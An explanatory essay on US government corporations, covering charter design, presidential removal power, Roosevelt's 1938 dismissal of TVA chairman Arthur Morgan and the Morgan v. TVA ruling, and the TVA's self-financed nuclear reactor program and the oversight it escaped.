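# Government corporations as vehicles for state technology projects, from the Tennessee Valley Authority to the Postal Service

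## What a government corporation is and what its charter decides

A government corporation is a body created by statute to carry out a public task that resembles a business. It is a separate legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and it usually has its own board, staff and income. American government corporations sell electricity, deliver mail and insure bank deposits. A government corporation's charter is the statute that creates it and sets its powers and duties.

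A legislature may create a government corporation when it wants a system of dams, a satellite network or a national mail service to belong to the public but run like a business, with customers, prices and construction plans that span many years. It may also want to keep the president's office out of daily operations. Franklin Roosevelt (1933), in *Call for Legislation to Create the Tennessee Valley Authority*, asked Congress for a corporation with the power of government but "the flexibility and initiative of a private enterprise". The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was to take over an idle wartime power project at Muscle Shoals and plan flood control, forestry and industry for a whole river basin.

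In practice, flexibility includes being able to settle disputes quickly. *Federal Government Corporations*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service overview for members of Congress, gives the example of a contractor who has a dispute with a government customer. If the customer is an ordinary agency, the contractor goes through a slow claims process, and if he wins, he waits for Congress to appropriate the money. The Justice Department, the Treasury, the White House budget office and the president may all get involved. If the customer is a government corporation, he can sue it and usually get a prompt settlement, which makes businesses more willing to deal with it.

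### The range of forms

American law has no single test for what counts as a government corporation. States have general incorporation laws for private companies, but Congress has never passed one for federal bodies, so each corporation has its own act and no two are quite alike. One part of federal law defines the term as any corporation that the government owns or controls, while another part lists government corporations by name. The list has 26 entries, including a corporation that dissolved in 1996 and the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development when handling a particular housing fund, but it omits the Postal Service. *Government Corporations* (1995), a report from GAO, the audit office of Congress, profiled 22. In 2011, the Congressional Research Service counted 17 agencies that sold a service and roughly covered their costs.

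Government corporations differ in form from executive departments. The first Congress set up three of these departments in 1789, for foreign affairs, war and the Treasury, under heads whom the president could dismiss. A department such as the Treasury gets its money mainly from congressional appropriations, and it follows the general federal laws on hiring, pay and purchasing.

In a wholly owned corporation, such as the TVA, the government holds all the capital. Such a corporation remains a federal agency, however much it looks like a company. In a 1995 case about the passenger railroad Amtrak, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot exempt a government corporation from the Constitution just by declaring it private in a statute.

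Mixed-ownership corporations have both government and private owners, as the first and second Banks of the United States did in the early republic. Congress now uses the label more loosely, applying it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, and to the Federal Home Loan Banks, which belong entirely to their borrowers.

A government-sponsored enterprise (GSE) is further removed from government than a government corporation. It is a financial company whose private owners elect most of its board and whose federal charter confines it to a public purpose, such as supporting mortgage lending. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans, is the best-known example. The Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government* (2011) adds to the statutory definition that investors believe the government would back a GSE's debts, though no law commits it to do so, and that the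 GSE can therefore borrow more easily.

The last form is a private company with a federal charter. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorized a for-profit satellite company, soon known as Comsat, that would not be a government agency. Shareholders elected twelve of its fifteen directors, and the president appointed the other three with the Senate's consent. Buying shares in an ordinary company is different because it requires no charter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts 29 federal ownership deals since January 2025, worth $26.5 billion, including one for a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

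A government body called a "corporation" is not necessarily a business. In 1948 President Truman proposed a sensible test, under which the corporate form suits programs that earn revenue, could pay their own way, and do a great deal of business with the public. The Legal Services Corporation and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting fail this test because both depend on annual appropriations and neither does commercial work. According to the Congressional Research Service, such bodies were made corporations largely to shield them from the government's central management offices and general management laws. A legislature may therefore choose the corporate form to give a body independence, even when it has no business to run.

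### Five choices in every charter

Because no general law provides defaults, the drafters of each charter must settle the same five matters: who appoints and removes the board; where the money comes from; which civil service, pay and procurement laws apply; which outside bodies can check the enterprise; and who owns it and can end it.

Congress has set up the leadership of government corporations in different ways. The president appoints the TVA's nine part-time directors with the Senate's consent, and the directors choose the chief executive. Cabinet-level officials make up the board of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which insures private pensions. Ginnie Mae, a corporation inside the housing department, has no board, only an administrator who answers to the secretary.

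Experts have long disagreed about whether government corporations should have boards. Marshall Dimock, a scholar of public administration, argued in 1949 that a separate entity under its own board was inherently better able to succeed than a department. Harold Seidman, another scholar in the field, replied a few years later that private companies need boards to represent their several owners, whereas a government corporation has only one owner. In 1981 the National Academy of Public Administration also opposed governing boards in most cases, because they may cut or confuse the line of authority from the president to the chief executive. That is a fair description of what boards do, but it is also a reason to have one if a legislature wants to keep the corporation at a distance from the president.

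A charter normally also sets a quorum, the number of members who must be in office or present before the board can lawfully act. The U.S. Code sets the TVA's quorum at five. Quorum rules give some power to anyone who can keep seats empty. The Senate can stall a board by refusing to confirm nominees, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out, and a president can do much the same by not nominating anyone.

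The second choice in a charter is how the corporation is funded. A department needs Congress to vote its funds, so legislators can regularly question its work and refuse it money. A self-financing corporation pays for its operations from sales and borrowing, so they mostly lose that opportunity. Congress can still limit how a corporation spends its revenue, and since 1945 it has had statutory controls on corporate budgets and audits, but it seldom uses the power to limit spending. The Congressional Research Service offers a plausible explanation: the projections are complicated, the effect on the federal budget is small, and members give the matter little attention until a corporation is in financial or political trouble. Self-financing therefore protects an enterprise from the legislature as well as from the president, and a legislature that grants it to limit the president's control may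 come to regret weakening its own.

A government corporation is an agency, so the laws that govern agencies, including those on staff and purchasing, apply to it unless Congress writes an exemption. Under the U.S. Code, the TVA's chief executive hires staff without regard to the civil service laws. The Code goes further for the Postal Service, exempting it from most federal law on contracts, property, employees, budgets and funds, apart from a list of exceptions. Until a 2004 reform changed the TVA's charter, no regular employee could earn more than a member of its board, an awkward rule for an enterprise that competes with private utilities for engineers and managers.

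External checks are the powers of auditors, licensing authorities, courts and the legislature to examine, refuse or stop what a corporation does. They vary considerably in strength. An auditor reports after the money is spent, while a licensing authority can refuse permission beforehand. Comsat, although private, needed the Federal Communications Commission to approve the technical characteristics of its satellites, license each ground station, and authorize its borrowing and any shares after the first issue. Many wholly government-owned corporations face nothing so systematic. No single office in the executive branch supervises them as a class, and in Congress each one falls under whichever committee handles its subject. A charter can therefore establish public ownership without much public supervision, or the reverse.

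The last choice is whether and how the corporation will end. Congress gave the TVA no closing date. It has closed many other corporations, usually after the emergency that produced them had passed. Notes in the U.S. Code record the end of the United States Spruce Production Corporation in 1946, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation in 1954, and many wartime companies. Congress can also sell a corporation. It formed the railroad Conrail in 1976 from seven bankrupt lines, put about $8 billion into it over ten years, and then sold it to private investors for about $2 billion. In return for that loss, the northeastern states got a working freight railroad back.

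Selling a government corporation can also end the government's control over a technology. In 1992 Congress moved the government's uranium enrichment plants from the Department of Energy into a wholly owned corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation, as a step toward privatization. Investors bought it in July 1998 for about $1.9 billion. Along with the plants, they acquired the right to commercialize a laser method of enriching uranium, on which the department had spent more than $2 billion. In June 1999 the company's board judged the method unprofitable and canceled it, to the dismay of department officials. The company had also inherited the foreign policy task of buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads at above-market prices, and by October 1999 it was asking Congress for relief from that obligation. Neither decision was surprising, since the directors now owed their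 duty to shareholders.

### Who can dismiss the board

Removal has produced more litigation than any other power in a charter. Under the Constitution, the president appoints senior officers with the Senate's consent, but the only means of dismissal it mentions is impeachment. Two rules have competed to fill the gap. Under at-will removal, the president can dismiss an official for any reason or none. Under for-cause protection, a statute allows dismissal only for stated faults, typically "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". *Myers v. United States* (1926) concerned a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, whom President Wilson had removed without the Senate consent that a statute required. The Supreme Court held that the power to dismiss executive officers belongs to the president alone. It limited that rule in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Roosevelt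 had dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because their minds did not "go along together" on policy, which was not one of the faults in the statute. The Court ruled unanimously that Congress could protect the members of such a commission because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. This ruling was the main legal support for independent boards for ninety years, until the Court overruled it in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

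Neither of the two older cases concerned a government corporation, and Congress has not set one removal rule for corporate boards. Under the U.S. Code, the governors of the Postal Service "may be removed only for cause". Other charters give a president more freedom to remove board members.

The rule matters so much because whoever can dismiss a board can usually direct it without issuing an order. If a president wants a corporation to cancel a project, and the charter leaves that decision to the board, he can make his opinion known, dismiss a director who resists, and nominate somebody who agrees with him. He may never need to dismiss a second director, because the others will expect the same treatment if they resist. A court or a committee will have no written instruction to examine.

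The Supreme Court relied on this logic in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A deficit law had given the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, the final say over automatic spending cuts. The president appointed him, but only Congress could start his removal. The Court struck the arrangement down, quoting the lower court's view that once an official is in office, it is the authority that can remove him "that he must fear and, in the performance of his functions, obey". Justice White dissented, arguing that Congress was most unlikely to remove a Comptroller General. The majority answered that constitutional structure cannot depend on whether an officer is on good terms with the people who can dismiss him. On that reasoning, the clause in the TVA's charter that lets Congress remove a director by concurrent resolution also looks constitutionally doubtful.

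*Bowsher* also shows that for-cause protection can be weak. Congress could remove the Comptroller General only for stated causes, including inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance, the same faults listed in the statute that protected Humphrey. In 1986 the majority called these terms very broad and thought Congress could use them to remove him over many kinds of disagreement. The strength of the protection therefore depends largely on who judges the cause and whether a court will review that judgment.

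White's practical point still partly applies to corporate boards. Dismissals can hurt a president politically, and the threat of dismissal works best on people who need the job. The TVA's charter sets a director's basic stipend at $45,000 a year and a postal governor's salary is $30,000, so a member with another career may be willing to be fired over a principle. Where the directors choose the chief executive, a president who wants a different one has to win over or replace a majority of them. He may be able to dismiss them in a day, but their successors need the Senate's consent, and the board cannot appoint anyone without a quorum.

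## Roosevelt's removal of TVA chairman Arthur Morgan in 1938

In March 1938, less than five years after asking Congress to create the TVA, Franklin Roosevelt dismissed its chairman, Arthur Morgan. Morgan had four years left in his term, disputed the president's power to end it, and sued. The TVA's charter gave directors long terms but did not clearly protect them from removal by the president, so the courts had to decide whether it limited his power to remove them.

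### The charter of 1933

The *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933* put three directors in charge. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and chose the chairman. The first three terms ran for three, six and nine years, and later terms for nine, so one seat came open every three years. Directors worked full time for $10,000 a year and the use of a government house near Muscle Shoals. They could not hold a financial interest in a power or fertilizer company. They also had to "profess a belief in the feasibility and wisdom" of the Act, which excluded anyone who opposed the government selling electricity.

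The chairman had no more power than the other directors. All authority belonged to the board, and two directors made a quorum. The TVA was a big construction agency that hired outside the civil service and could dismiss staff at will, so its jobs could easily have gone to party workers. To prevent this, section 6 of the Act required the board to hire and promote on "merit and efficiency" and banned any political test.

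Two clauses of the TVA Act dealt with removing a director. Section 4(f) let the two houses of Congress remove any director, whenever they liked, by passing a concurrent resolution. A concurrent resolution does not need the president's signature, so Congress could dismiss a director whom the president wanted to keep. Under section 6, a director whom the president found guilty of political hiring "shall be removed from office by the President". Congress did not specify whether the president could dismiss a director for any other reason.

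### Two votes to one

Roosevelt appointed three men to the TVA's board. Arthur Morgan, the chairman, was a civil engineer who had run a flood-control agency in Ohio and then Antioch College, and he hoped the TVA would remake the valley's farms, industries, housing and schools. Harcourt Morgan, who was no relation, was president of the University of Tennessee and knew agriculture. David Lilienthal, a lawyer in his thirties, had chaired Wisconsin's public service commission. According to Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA*, Roosevelt and Arthur Morgan both expected the chairman to run the enterprise, but Roosevelt never made this clear to the other two. In August 1933 they outvoted the chairman to gain complete autonomy over their own parts of the program.

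The worst disagreement was about electricity. Commonwealth and Southern, a holding company led by Wendell Willkie, controlled nearly all the private utilities in the valley. Arthur Morgan wanted to divide the territory with Willkie and avoid a fight. Lilienthal did not trust the utilities to keep a bargain, and he thought the Act obliged the TVA to put city systems and cooperatives first. Roosevelt overruled Lilienthal, and early in 1934 the TVA and Willkie's company agreed to share the market. Within months, stockholders sued to stop the Alabama Power Company from carrying out the agreement, arguing that the TVA had no constitutional right to sell power. The suit made Lilienthal look right about the utilities. By early 1936 he and Harcourt Morgan were voting against the chairman on almost every question.

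Lilienthal's three-year term ended in the spring of 1936. Arthur Morgan told Roosevelt he would resign if Lilienthal got another term. He also proposed a reorganization under which the chairman would nominate a general manager and the board would need a unanimous vote on policy. The unanimity rule would have given the outvoted chairman a veto. Roosevelt reappointed Lilienthal, and Morgan stayed.

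Morgan then made the quarrel public. In 1937 he attacked his colleagues in magazine articles, including one in the *Atlantic Monthly* that cast doubt on their honesty. Roosevelt wrote to him in September that he must either withdraw the suggestion or produce facts. *Excerpts from the Press Conference* (1938) records Roosevelt telling reporters that Morgan came to see him about two weeks later and said he had no question about the other directors' personal integrity. Roosevelt recalled replying, "Well, for Heaven's sake don't do it again."

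In the most dangerous lawsuit the TVA had faced, eighteen utility companies asked a court to strike down the TVA Act. During the lawsuit, Arthur Morgan circulated charges inside the TVA that its lawyers had behaved unethically in the case. John Lord O'Brian, an outside lawyer whom the TVA had brought in as special counsel, reviewed the file and talked to witnesses. He wrote to Morgan that the charges had "no real foundation in fact" and had demoralized the lawyers in the middle of the trial. Roosevelt later printed the letter in *Transmittal to Congress of the Record of the Removal of the Chairman* (1938).

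The last quarrel concerned the Berry marble claims, in which claimants sought millions of dollars from the government for marble deposits. All three directors suspected that the marble was worthless and the claims dishonest. On the advice of the TVA's lawyers, Lilienthal and Harcourt Morgan voted to let an independent expert value the deposits under an agreement that bound neither side. Arthur Morgan thought the procedure would make the claims harder to contest. This was an ordinary disagreement over litigation tactics, but on March 3, 1938, he told the newspapers that the real difficulty had been to secure "honesty, openness, decency, and fairness in Government".

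### The White House hearings

Roosevelt summoned all three directors to his office for March 11. At a press conference on March 8, a reporter asked whether the Act let him require a director's resignation. "I have not the faintest idea, not the faintest," he answered. He also refused to predict the outcome, comparing himself to a court that had yet to hear the evidence.

Roosevelt was not a neutral judge. Lilienthal's journal, quoted in Invention & Technology, records that on March 3 he called the chairman "a befuddled old man". A few days later the president described his plan for the hearing to Lilienthal, one of the parties, and asked for his opinion; Lilienthal thought it was a grand idea.

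The first session lasted about six hours. Roosevelt told the directors he wanted facts about the charges of dishonesty and misconduct and was not there to settle TVA policy. Arthur Morgan read a statement saying the meeting could not be "an effective or useful fact-finding occasion" and that proving his charges was "not the work of a morning". He did not reply when asked whether a week or two would be enough, and said he would answer only to a committee of Congress.

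The other two directors answered his charges and accused him of holding private talks with utility executives, a large prospective customer and an equipment manufacturer while the TVA was negotiating with private interests. They also complained that he had failed to send the president a telegram as the board had directed. At a second session on March 18, Morgan offered only a few facts about the marble claims, "by way of illustration." *Power of the President to remove members of Tennessee Valley Authority* (1938), an Attorney General's opinion dated the same day, concluded that the TVA was an executive agency and that the president could therefore remove its directors, according to a later Justice Department opinion.

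On March 21 Roosevelt read out his findings. He asked Morgan either to withdraw the charges publicly and promise to cooperate or to resign, and gave him until 2:30 the next afternoon to offer any reason against further action. Morgan did neither, and the president removed him effective March 23. The removal letter gave three grounds: Morgan had made "grave and libelous charges" against his fellow directors without justification, obstructed the TVA's work, and refused to give the president the facts behind his charges or answer questions about the charges against him.

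The record supports the first of these grounds, since Morgan had repeatedly accused his colleagues of dishonesty and, given ten days to produce evidence, had produced almost none. The second, obstruction, was more doubtful. Roosevelt conceded that on a divided board "it is difficult to draw the line where dissent becomes obstruction", and that a president should not frighten a minority into going along. He thought the telegram trivial by itself and relied on the accumulation of incidents, especially the interference with the lawsuit. He also accepted the charge as true partly because Morgan had not denied it. The third ground, insubordination for refusing to answer the president, holds only if a TVA director is the president's subordinate, which was the point in dispute.

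### What Congress found

Morgan got his congressional inquiry. The Harvard Crimson argued on March 25 that Roosevelt had made one inevitable by removing him. In his message to Congress that day, Roosevelt accepted that Congress could investigate whenever it liked. The Joint Committee on Investigation of Tennessee Valley Authority (1939) held hearings from May 25 to November 21, 1938, under Senator Vic Donahey, an Ohio Democrat.

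Twelve experts from the Comptroller General's office went through the TVA's books. Senator James Davis, a Pennsylvania Republican, objected that the public would not trust one government agency to investigate another. TIME reported that Donahey agreed to let an outside accountant check the work.

Five Democrats and one Republican signed the majority report in 1939. They found that the TVA had carried out the main purposes of its Act honestly and efficiently. TIME quoted them as calling the charges Morgan had insisted on bringing to this forum "without foundation, not supported by evidence". The Online Books Page lists minority views by Davis and two congressmen, Thomas Jenkins and Charles Wolverton, in the printed report. The split was mostly along party lines, so the majority's praise for one of Roosevelt's favorite agencies is not conclusive. But one Republican did sign, and the accountants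 worked for an official the president could not freely dismiss.

### *Morgan v. TVA*

The inquiry did not address whether the removal was legal. Senator Styles Bridges of New Hampshire had called it "an American Dreyfus case", after the French officer whom a court-martial wrongly convicted of treason in 1894. By August 1939, TIME reported, most Americans had forgotten Morgan and were surprised to learn that he was still contesting his removal. He wanted $2,961.66 in back salary and a declaration that he was still in office.

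In the trial court, the government conceded that Roosevelt had not removed Morgan on any ground in the statute. Nobody had accused Morgan of political hiring, the one situation in which section 6 of the TVA Act ordered the president to dismiss a director. In *Morgan v. Tennessee Valley Authority*, Judge Taylor (1939) ruled for the government on narrow grounds. He was willing to assume that the TVA resembled the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the Supreme Court had protected in *Humphrey's Executor*, and that Congress could therefore have limited the president's power to remove TVA directors. But he found that Congress had not tried to. The trade commission's statute listed the causes for which the president "may" remove a commissioner, and the Supreme Court had read that list as complete. Taylor reasoned that section 6, by ordering the president to dismiss a director in one situation,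 did not take away the president's power to do so in others.

Morgan appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee. He relied on an old rule of interpretation that a statute listing some ways of doing something excludes the others. The TVA Act listed two ways to remove a director. Congress could do it for any reason by its own resolution, and the president could do it for political hiring. Congress had also chosen a concurrent resolution, which does not involve the president, over a joint resolution, which normally needs his signature. Morgan argued that this showed Congress meant to keep the discretion to itself.

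Judge Simons (1940), writing for a three-judge court in *Morgan v. Tennessee Valley Authority*, rejected this. He began with what Congress knew in 1933. *Myers*, the 1926 ruling that the president alone may dismiss executive officers, was recent and famous, and *Humphrey's Executor* was still two years away. The Supreme Court had also held in 1903 that only "very clear and explicit language" could take away the power to remove an officer. *Humphrey's Executor* later weakened that rule, as Taylor had noted, but the Congress of 1933 could not have foreseen this. If its members had wanted to limit the president, they had every reason to say so plainly.

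Simons then showed that Congress knew how to rule out removal for unlisted causes. When it created the office of Comptroller General in 1921, it listed the causes for which the holder could lose the job and added that he could be removed "for no other cause and in no other manner except by impeachment". The TVA Act has no such phrase. This is the best argument in the opinion, because it compares the TVA Act with a law Congress wrote when it plainly wanted to protect an official.

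Simons's next point was weaker. While the case was pending in the trial court, Roosevelt nominated James Pope to Morgan's seat, and the Senate confirmed Pope after a senator had asked whether the seat was vacant. Simons took this as a sign that at least one house of Congress had not meant to reserve the removal power to itself. But the senators who voted on Pope in 1939 were not deciding what both houses had meant in 1933, and they may simply have wanted a third director.

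Morgan also pointed to the Act as a whole, including the TVA's duty to report to Congress. Simons replied with a longer list of the president's duties. The president approved sales of the TVA's land, decided which other agencies should help it, and approved how it divided the cost of its dams among navigation, flood control, power and other uses. Section 17 also let him investigate whether officials had given private parties an unfair advantage in connection with government dams in the river basin. Simons treated the March hearings as an investigation under that section. Roosevelt had instead justified them by his constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

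Simons added that Morgan's reading would make section 4(f) constitutionally doubtful, because it would give Congress the sole discretion to dismiss executive officers. He avoided the problem by reading the clause as a second way to remove a director, alongside the president's power. The clause was still in the U.S. Code in June 2026.

Morgan's remaining argument relied on *Humphrey's Executor*. He argued that the TVA, like the trade commission, did partly legislative work and that its directors were therefore protected from removal until their terms ended. Simons examined the TVA's daily work. It built dams, generated electricity and managed government property, much of which executive departments had done before. It adopted bylaws and made decisions, as any board of directors does, but it did not judge disputes between private citizens or between citizens and the government. He concluded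 that the TVA "is predominantly an administrative arm of the executive department".

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 17, 1941 (*Decisions Denying Certiorari*, 1941). Felix Frankfurter took no part. The order gives no reason for this, but he had taught Lilienthal at Harvard and recommended him to Roosevelt for the board in 1933. Declining to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's decision, so the Sixth Circuit's ruling stood without the Supreme Court's approval.

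J. E.'s *Constitutional Law*, a 1941 comment in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, read the ruling broadly. It pointed out that the postmaster's statute in *Myers* listed no particular grounds for removal, whereas the TVA Act named specific methods and a specific cause. It concluded that the president could now dismiss a mainly executive officer whatever limits Congress attached to the office. The Sixth Circuit did not need to go that far, because Simons held that Congress had set no limit on the president's power to remove TVA directors.

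### Whether the charter should have protected Morgan

Roosevelt's argument was about management as much as law. He wrote that if an official could accuse his colleagues of corruption, refuse to give the president any facts and demand a congressional committee, "efficient administrative management of government would be destroyed in short order". The timing supports his argument, because the congressional committee did not report until 1939. If he had waited for its report, two directors would have worked under an accusation of dishonesty from their own chairman while the utilities' lawsuit went on.

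But the board was not deadlocked, since two directors could pass anything they liked and had been doing so for years. Morgan offered to answer to Congress, which had created the TVA and given itself the power to dismiss him. The courts also gave Roosevelt more power than his complaint justified. The complaint is a good reason to let a president dismiss a director who makes reckless charges and will not back them up, but not to let him dismiss one for disagreeing about electricity rates.

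Morgan argued to the Sixth Circuit that Congress had given TVA directors nine-year terms to stop any one president from reorganizing the board for political ends. This is plausible, since there is little point in staggering three long terms if a president can remove all the directors at once. But a fixed term can also just set the date when an official must leave or win reappointment. The postmaster in *Myers* had a four-year term, and the Supreme Court still upheld his removal before it ended.

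The staggered terms were a weak defense against the president anyway. A seat opened every three years, so a president serving four years would fill one or two of the three, and two were a majority. Even one appointment could be enough. Roosevelt settled the TVA's power policy without removing anyone when he gave Lilienthal a second term in May 1936. After the Supreme Court dismissed the utilities' case in January 1939, Lilienthal and Willkie agreed that the TVA would buy the Tennessee Electric Power Company for $78.4 million, as Financial History (2022) recounts. Morgan could have voted against that policy until 1942 without stopping it.

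Morgan also argued that the corporate form implied independence. Roosevelt had said the TVA should have the initiative of a private enterprise, and Morgan reasoned that such an enterprise could not be under executive control. But a company's initiative comes from its freedom to hire, buy, build and sell without asking permission each time, and the 1933 Act gave the TVA much of that freedom. Even with that freedom, a private company's directors answer to its shareholders, and the Act did not clearly establish whether the president or Congress should act for the TVA's owner.

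The government's lawyers emphasized to Judge Taylor that Roosevelt had acted "after inquiry, and for a stated cause". Roosevelt had held three hearings, published the transcript and given reasons that might have satisfied an ordinary for-cause clause. The case established a rule that required none of these steps, and presidents dismissed TVA directors again in 2020 and 2025.

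## TVA's nuclear construction program and the checks it escaped

Morgan's lawsuit settled who could dismiss the TVA's directors. Their spending was a separate matter, which Congress controlled through appropriations for the TVA's first quarter-century. A new power plant usually needed a vote, and a president could leave a plant he disliked out of his budget, as Dwight Eisenhower did in the 1950s with a coal plant that the TVA wanted near Memphis. In 1959 Congress gave up this control. Within ten years the TVA had begun a program of 17 nuclear reactors, of which it eventually finished seven.

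### Borrowing instead of appropriations

The 1959 amendment to the TVA Act made the power program self-financing. The TVA would cover the program's running costs from electricity sales and sell bonds to build new plants, repaying the bonds from later electricity revenue. Its other work, such as flood control and navigation, still depended mainly on appropriations.

Congress kept one control over the borrowing, a ceiling on outstanding bonds. GAO's *Tennessee Valley Authority* (1995), an audit of the TVA's finances, records that Congress set the ceiling at $750 million in 1959 and then raised it four times, in 1966 to $1.75 billion, in 1970 to $5 billion, in 1975 to $15 billion and in 1979 to $30 billion. Each increase took an act of Congress, which gave legislators a chance to question the program. But the 1979 increase was far larger than anyone then thought the reactors would require, so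 the TVA did not have to ask for another, however badly construction went.

Private utilities also borrow to build, but a state utility commission approves their retail rates and often their choice of new plants, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale rates. Neither regulator has ever had this authority over the TVA. Its three directors set the rates and decided what to build. Federal appeals courts have declined to review the rates, treating them as within the board's discretion.

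Lenders might have imposed some discipline on the TVA, but investors assumed that the federal government would stand behind the TVA's bonds, even though the government explicitly does not guarantee them. According to GAO, Standard & Poor's gave the bonds its top rating because of the TVA's links to the government, without analyzing the risk of default.

Customers had little influence either. The TVA sold most of its electricity through 160 city systems and cooperatives, whose contracts required them to buy all their power from it. In the late 1980s Memphis, its largest customer, began looking for other suppliers. The TVA gave the city some concessions, and in 1989 it began requiring distributors to give ten years' notice before leaving, up from four. A 1992 federal law also kept competitors from using the TVA's transmission lines to reach its customers. The remaining check was the president,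 who could dismiss directors at will after the *Morgan* ruling, but no president dismissed one over the reactors.

### Seventeen reactors

The TVA had good reason to expect growth, because demand for electricity in the valley was rising by about 8 percent a year in the 1960s. Like much of the industry, it expected sales to double every decade. Nuclear plants were also expected to pollute less than coal plants. GAO dates the plan for 17 reactors at seven sites to 1966.

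| Plant | Reactors | Construction began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry | 3 | 1967–68 | In service 1974–77; shut down 1985; restarted between 1991 and 2007 |
| Sequoyah | 2 | 1970 | In service 1981–82; shut down 1985; restarted 1988–89 |
| Watts Bar | 2 | 1973 | In service 1996 and 2016 |
| Bellefonte | 2 | 1974 | Never finished |
| Hartsville | 4 | 1976–77 | Canceled 1982 and 1984 |
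| Phipps Bend | 2 | 1977 | Canceled 1982 |
| Yellow Creek | 2 | 1978 | Canceled 1984 |

The forecast proved wrong after the 1973 energy crisis, when electricity use fell. The TVA's price increases probably made the drop worse. Its industrial customers calculated that their rates went up 38 percent in 1975 and 46 percent in 1976, and many closed or moved plants. Yet the TVA began eight more reactors between 1976 and 1978, just after Congress had tripled its debt ceiling. It later canceled all eight after spending almost $5 billion on them.

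Safety was the other problem. In March 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry set fire to the insulation around electrical cables while using a candle to check for air leaks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, issued extensive new rules after the fire and again after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The rules covered plants already under construction, making them slower and more expensive to finish.

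In 1985, after repeated safety and regulatory concerns, the TVA shut down all five of its licensed reactors. One of them, Browns Ferry 3, had received the NRC's lowest ratings for quality assurance and plant operations between 1980 and 1984. For two years the TVA generated no nuclear power. At Congress's request, GAO's *TVA Nuclear Power* (1986) examined the effect on ratepayers, but most of the money had already been spent by then.

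Watts Bar 1 entered service in 1996, 23 years after construction began. The TVA resumed work on Watts Bar 2 in 2007 with a budget of about $2.5 billion, spent about $4.7 billion, and brought the reactor into service in 2016.

### The cost of unfinished reactors

By September 1994 the TVA had spent over $25 billion on nuclear power, but only about $5 billion of that had gone to the three reactors then running. It owed $26 billion, and 35 percent of its revenue went to interest. Nuclear plants made up 69 percent of the value of its property and equipment but generated 14 percent of its electricity.

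The TVA kept most of the cost of its unfinished and idle reactors out of customers' bills by counting them as construction in progress. It charged customers interest on the debt but left $14 billion of the capital cost for later. Any utility does this while it builds a plant, but GAO considered the size and length of the TVA's deferral unique. It calculated that recovering the cost would require about 9 percent more revenue a year for at least 22 years. Deferring the cost helped the TVA hold its rates steady from 1988, and also spared its board from complaints that might have forced it to reconsider.

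The board's reason for continuing was that the reactors were nearly done. In 1994 the TVA estimated that, excluding past spending, finishing Watts Bar 1 would provide power at 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, against about 3.5 cents for alternatives. Excluding past spending is correct when deciding whether to finish a project, but the comparison depends on an honest estimate of the remaining cost, and estimates that are repeatedly too low will keep making the project look worth finishing. At the end of fiscal 1990 the TVA thought it had $476 million left to spend on Watts Bar 1. Over the next four years it spent nearly $1.7 billion, and it still had $355 million to go.

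GAO redid the calculation with assumptions closer to the TVA's record. With higher costs and the performance of the three reactors then running, the power would cost 2.8 cents. With another year's delay and the average performance of all five licensed reactors since they started, it would cost 5.6 cents, more than the alternatives. An outside regulator could have required this kind of test before the TVA spent the money.

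The TVA also neglected its working coal plants because it expected the reactors to replace them. It cut capital spending on the coal plants from $522 million in 1980 to $118 million in 1987, in constant dollars, and breakdowns became frequent.

The TVA told the auditors that it was a healthy corporation, well able to service its debt. It was right that it could service the debt, since it never defaulted, and its seven reactors now supply around 40 percent of its power. But repayment took much longer than it planned. GAO reported in 1999 that the TVA had set out two years earlier to cut the debt by about half, to $14 billion, by 2007. Electricity Forum's *TVA may face debt cap* put the debt at $25.2 billion in 2008. Since then, inflation has reduced the burden more than repayment has.

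### The checks that worked

Unlike the auditors and congressional committees, the NRC could refuse the TVA an operating license. The TVA needed one even though it was a government body, and the NRC had no stake in its construction schedule. In 1985 the TVA certified that Watts Bar 1 was ready for its license. The NRC withheld it for more than ten years, and between 1990 and 1993 the two agreed on 28 corrective programs, one of which required the TVA to replace 457 miles of electrical cable. In some cases the TVA had certified that a safety problem was resolved when, according to the NRC, it was not.

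Much of the information came from the staff. The NRC received more than 5,000 employee concerns about faulty construction and management at Watts Bar. Federal law prohibits nuclear operators from punishing workers who report safety problems, but the reports mattered mainly because the NRC could keep the reactor closed. If employees had complained only to the TVA's board, their reports would have gone to people with strong reasons to finish the plant.

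Licensing could not address wasteful spending, however. The NRC mainly regulates safety and does not set electricity rates, so it could require the TVA to build a reactor properly but not to justify the cost to its customers.

The Endangered Species Act stopped a different TVA project, the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. In 1973 a zoologist found the snail darter there, a small fish that the dam would have wiped out. The Act forbids federal agencies to jeopardize an endangered species, and it covers the TVA, which is a federal agency despite its corporate form. The Act also lets private citizens sue, and Hiram Hill, a law student, did so with others. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the TVA could not complete the dam, although it was nearly finished and Congress had kept voting money for it.

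Congress responded by creating a committee of senior officials that could grant exemptions from the Act. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused one for Tellico, largely because the dam's benefits did not justify even the cost of finishing it. A few months later Congress overrode the committee with a clause in a spending bill, so the courts could no longer enforce the Act against the dam, and the TVA closed its gates that November. No outside body with a veto examined whether the TVA's half-built reactors were worth finishing.

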